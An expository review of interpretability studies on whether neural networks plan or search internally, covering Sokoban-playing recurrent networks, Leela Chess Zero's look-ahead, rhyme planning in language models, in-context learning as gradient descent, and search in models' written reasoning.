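*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a network of the same design. The paper counts a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

For every square, they fitted one probe to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which a box would next leave it. The possible outputs of each probe were up, down, left, right and never. Its only input was the 32 numbers for that square in one layer, yet it did far better than a probe fitted to the board itself.

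When Bush and colleagues drew the answers as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first formed a short route, then replaced it with a longer one that wasn't blocked. These were selected examples, but across 1,000 levels, the plans also became more accurate on average when the network had five extra steps of computation.

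Bush and colleagues then rewrote the plans. For each possible answer $k$, a probe has a list of weights $w_k$, and it scores that answer as $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is the square's activations. Adding $w_k$ to the activations raises the score:

$$w_k \cdot (g + w_k) = w_k \cdot g + |w_k|^2$$

The researchers built levels that the player could finish by a short route or a longer one. They added the "never" weights along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the player took the long route and finished the level in 98.8% of trials. In levels where a box had a short and a long route, the network pushed it along the long one in 80.6% of trials. Random changes of similar size succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. The network therefore seems to act on the plan that the probes decode.

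Results from different points in training fit this account. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies in which the probes worked well were also the ones that benefited from extra time.

### Information that the network doesn't use

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues did a similar study at about the same time, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They used difficult standard levels rather than specially designed ones and tried to change single moves. Their results show how large the gap can be between how well information can be decoded from a network and how much the network uses it. The decoding score below is a standard measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100.

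| What the probe predicts | Decoding score | Changes that worked, on average | Changes that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box's next push | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player's next step from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best case, a change counts as successful if the network accepted any alternative direction that didn't immediately jam the box. The probe for the next box was right fairly often, but changing the activations it read rarely changed which box the network moved next. Someone relying on decoding alone would have concluded that the network uses a plan for the order of the boxes, though it may not use one. The evidence that it plans the boxes' routes is much stronger, and those plans extend far ahead.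 The probe for routes predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step loses reward. They argue that this gives the network time to improve its plan. Most circles start in the first five steps of a level, and the plan improves faster during a circle than at comparable times in other levels. When they made the network wait six steps before it could move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they retrained it with a "wait" action that lost less reward than walking, the network replaced many of the circling steps with waiting.

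The network had only nine updates per move, and training had apparently given it a way to get more computing time by pausing. The extra time matters most where an early mistake makes the level unsolvable. In levels that the network could solve only after a pause, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon when it did not pause.

Pausing began to help within the first 70 million training steps, and the benefit then kept growing on hard levels. On medium levels it later levelled off or shrank slightly, perhaps because the network had learned when those levels needed more thought. Labiosa and Hanna's controller also planned less in familiar layouts.

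### How the network builds its plan

A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found, without needing probes, that 59 of the network's 96 channels are maps of future movement. A high number on a square in a "down" channel, for example, means that a box there will move down. When they erased the memory in these channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the movement channels lowered it by 41.3%.

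They then examined the weights that connect the channels and proposed the following procedure:

1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the player by starting a short stretch of path beside them.
2. Other weights extend each stretch square by square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They prefer to go straight and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the path. The negative numbers can also spread back along it and erase it, so that another route can take over.
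4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The procedure tends to find short routes without measuring their length. If a path grows by one square from each end at every update, a four-square route is complete after two updates and a ten-square route after five. By then the procedure has usually settled on the shorter route.

Changing the weights had the effects this account predicts. Switching off the suppressing connections between two directions left two equally good routes active at the same time. Strengthening the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 helped the network solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Four other independently trained networks contained the same main mechanisms.

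### Is this search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They hadn't found a value for each plan or any mechanism that compared plans. The network also didn't need more thinking time on levels where a standard search program has to examine more positions.

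The 2025 study found that the network can hold competing routes at the same time and has a mechanism for choosing between them, which was part of what had been missing. Taufeeque and colleagues now call the network a mesa-optimizer and say that it settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist.

Whether the network plans is less clear under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Its candidates are partial routes, and it represents the targets. The strength of a route works as a rough score, because targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But the network doesn't seem to add up the merits of a complete plan. Training deducted 0.1 points of reward for every step, while the network's internal score ignores route length. Ties go to the direction with the stronger built-in weights.

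The network therefore counts as an optimizer if contests between pieces of a route are a form of search, but not if search requires evaluating whole plans. The broader meaning of search seems better, since the 2019 definition doesn't require complete plans and the person planning a grocery trip in Wentworth's example doesn't compare complete trips either. The network is still a borderline case, and it arose under favourable conditions: a huge variety of levels, irreversible mistakes, lasting memory and repeated updates.

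The layout of the memory probably helped too. The river-crossing agents in the evolutionary simulations spread values across a map in a similar way, but their designers had built that procedure, whereas here gradient descent had to find it. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without this kind of memory and in a network that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it's still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

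### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network alone. The network chooses a move by running its 15 layers once, yet it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

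The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, because these were more likely to require look-ahead. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 when choosing the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a 50% chance into 13%. Replacing those for the most important of the unrelated squares reduced the odds only enough to turn 50% into about 37%.

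They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million similar numbers. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it alone to zero could cut a 50% chance of the correct move to 18% or less. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

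Jenner and colleagues ran two of the three kinds of test. They could decode the third move and change the output, but they had no equivalent of giving the Sokoban network extra thinking time. They followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares it with other lines, which is what they would call search. The puzzles were also unusually hard, so the network may rely on heuristics in ordinary positions.

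Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The paper also gives evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves, though this varies greatly with the position. Considering several lines is closer to search than following only one, but showing that the network searches would also require finding where it compares one line with another.

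### When a heuristic overrules look-ahead

A network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first at some layer but chose a different one at the end. In nearly half of these puzzles, the right move led to checkmate.

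Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles and found similar signs of look-ahead, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The network seemed to work out the winning line and then discard it. The winning moves were mostly checks, captures and sacrifices, but in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Its later layers gave more weight to safety, such as reducing the opponent's threats.

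To test whether this preference was to blame, they altered the activations in a late layer so that the opponent's threats had less influence. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The change also made it fail some puzzles it had solved before, and they tested the cause in only one network. Still, the result suggests that finding a planning mechanism in a network is not enough to show that the mechanism controls what the network does.

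### Storing the results of a search

Leela's training explains how a network can acquire strong heuristics from search. The full program explores possible continuations and visits promising moves more often. Training then adjusts the network to predict the share of visits that each move received. If $n_m$ is the number of visits to move $m$, $N$ the total, and $\pi(m)$ the probability that the network gives to the move, training lowers

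$$L = -\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N} \log \pi(m)$$

Suppose a search makes 800 visits, with 600 to a knight move, 160 to a rook move and 40 to all other moves combined. The network learns to give these probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%. It can then favor the knight move in a similar position without exploring any continuations. Its probabilities also guide later searches, whose results can train a better network. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network.

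Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. The transformer then played without any external search, although Stockfish had searched to produce the evaluations it learned from. Jenner and colleagues describe networks of this kind as arguably approaching grandmaster level, and consider Leela's network at least as strong. The Stockfish-trained network may also have learned some internal look-ahead, as Leela's did, but we can't establish this from its strength alone.

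Stored results are least reliable in unusual positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles the network got wrong, an average of 93.1% of visits went to the correct move, so the training target would have been right. But such positions had probably never come up in training, and the network applied a preference for safety that usually works.

Chess has even more variety than Sokoban, and variety favours methods that work in new positions. But Leela's network makes only one pass per move, and the version that Jenner and colleagues tested has no memory of earlier positions, so it can't keep extending a plan. This may be why it combines a few moves of look-ahead with many heuristics, while the Sokoban network can develop a route over dozens of updates.

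### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model could write a rhyming line by choosing each word as it comes and finding a rhyme only at the end, or by choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first strategy improvisation and the second planning. A model counts as planning only if it represents the later word in advance and this representation influences the words that lead up to it.

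In the best-known case, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in 2025 how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that the model had two possible rhymes active in advance, "rabbit" and "habit". The activity linked to "rabbit" influenced what the model wrote, since suppressing it changed the output.

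Later studies tested models whose weights anyone can download. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 of them, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. It distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents a rhyme by the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which it chooses the words leading up to the rhyme to fit it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only the first of these in the Qwen-3 models. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, changing the activity linked to one rhyme made the model end the line with another. To test backward planning, the researchers took the middle of a line that a model had written with this activity changed and gave it to the same model with the activity left alone. If the model had chosen those words to prepare for the new rhyme, they should have led to it again. Instead, the model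 went back to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. This figure is somewhat inflated because the test used only couplets that the model had already rhymed successfully.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, got a more negative result from three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three, a probe could decode information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and it did better in larger models. But only the largest Gemma model they tested, with 27 billion weights, changed its rhyme much when they replaced those activations. The others kept relying on the word at the end of the first line. In the Gemma model, the activations that determined the rhyme shifted from that word to the line break around the 30th layer. Five of the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words, accounted for about 90% of the effect.

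The studies' results may conflict partly because they used different interventions. Strengthening a rhyme inside a model shows that the model can respond to such a signal. Replacing the activations at the line break shows whether the model normally uses them to choose its rhyme. A model could respond to the first intervention but not the second if it normally chooses its rhyme using activations elsewhere.

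Language models train on an enormous variety of text, so variety alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce planning. A rhyme may not need much planning, since the model can look back at the first line at any point and still find a suitable word at the end. Training also rewards every word separately, which makes improvisation a strong strategy. Even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the presence of two active candidate rhymes doesn't show that the model compared where each would lead. The evidence supports the view that some models plan a few words ahead, but not that they search internally.

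### Learning from examples as optimization

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues see a different kind of optimizer in language models. They argued in 2023 that transformers can learn from examples in their input by running something like gradient descent inside a single pass. Suppose the input contains examples $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, and the network must predict the answer for a new case $x$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, from weights of zero and with step size $\eta$, gives the prediction $\eta \sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x)$. This is a sum of the earlier answers, weighted by how much each example resembles the new case, and transformers are well suited to calculating such sums. A network that does this reduces an error of its own while it runs, and von Oswald and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues object that fitting a line to examples isn't the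 behaviour of an agent. Jenner and colleagues consider it quite different from look-ahead and add that many studies of such learning test only behaviour. The ridge regression in Raventós and colleagues' experiments raises a further doubt, because a network can reach the same predictions by a direct formula rather than gradient descent.

### Search in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them memory and computing time that a single pass lacks. Readers can also check those steps for signs of search.

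*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a clear case of planning in Sokoban. The researchers first trained a model on worked examples with two boxes and two candidate plans. They then gave it puzzles with three boxes and rewarded it only for solving them. After 100 steps of this training, the model wrote a plan, predicted its outcome, and wrote another only if the plan failed. In one puzzle, it rejected two plans before finding a third that succeeded.

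The reward made the model more selective about when to search. Before this training, the first plan had failed in only 32% of the cases where the model wrote a second one. Afterwards, it had failed in 100% of them. The model's behavior appears to meet the strict definition of search, because the model compares the predicted results of possible plans with a goal. But the examples had already taught it to write and consider alternatives, so the reward alone didn't produce the search.

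The text a model writes may not show how it chooses. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a model trained to play tic-tac-toe. On one board, the model wrote that there were two O's and one empty square, when there were one O and six empty squares. It still chose the best move. On another board, it wrote out an "if I go here, you must go there" plan but misdescribed the rows. The researchers think the model was responding to features of the prompt rather than searching from an accurate picture of the board.

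The first board is the better evidence, because some of the moves there would lose. On the second, both remaining squares lose if the opponent replies correctly, so the model couldn't have made a worse choice. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but other models have the problem too. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 300 papers in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, and they warn that written reasoning can contain inconsistencies and justifications made up after the fact.

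Training can also turn written search into heuristics, much as Leela's network stores the results of its program's search. Rewarding a model for correct answers makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. If similar problems keep coming up, the model may learn to choose the approach that used to win the comparison without comparing it to others first. It might still write out the alternatives, even though they no longer affect its choice.

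The interventions on the Sokoban network suggest a way to test whether a model relies on its written search or has already settled on a move. A researcher could change one predicted outcome in the written plan, so that a good route appears to end with a box stuck in a corner, and let the model continue. A model that relies on the search should then look for another route, while one that had already settled on its move would probably make it anyway.
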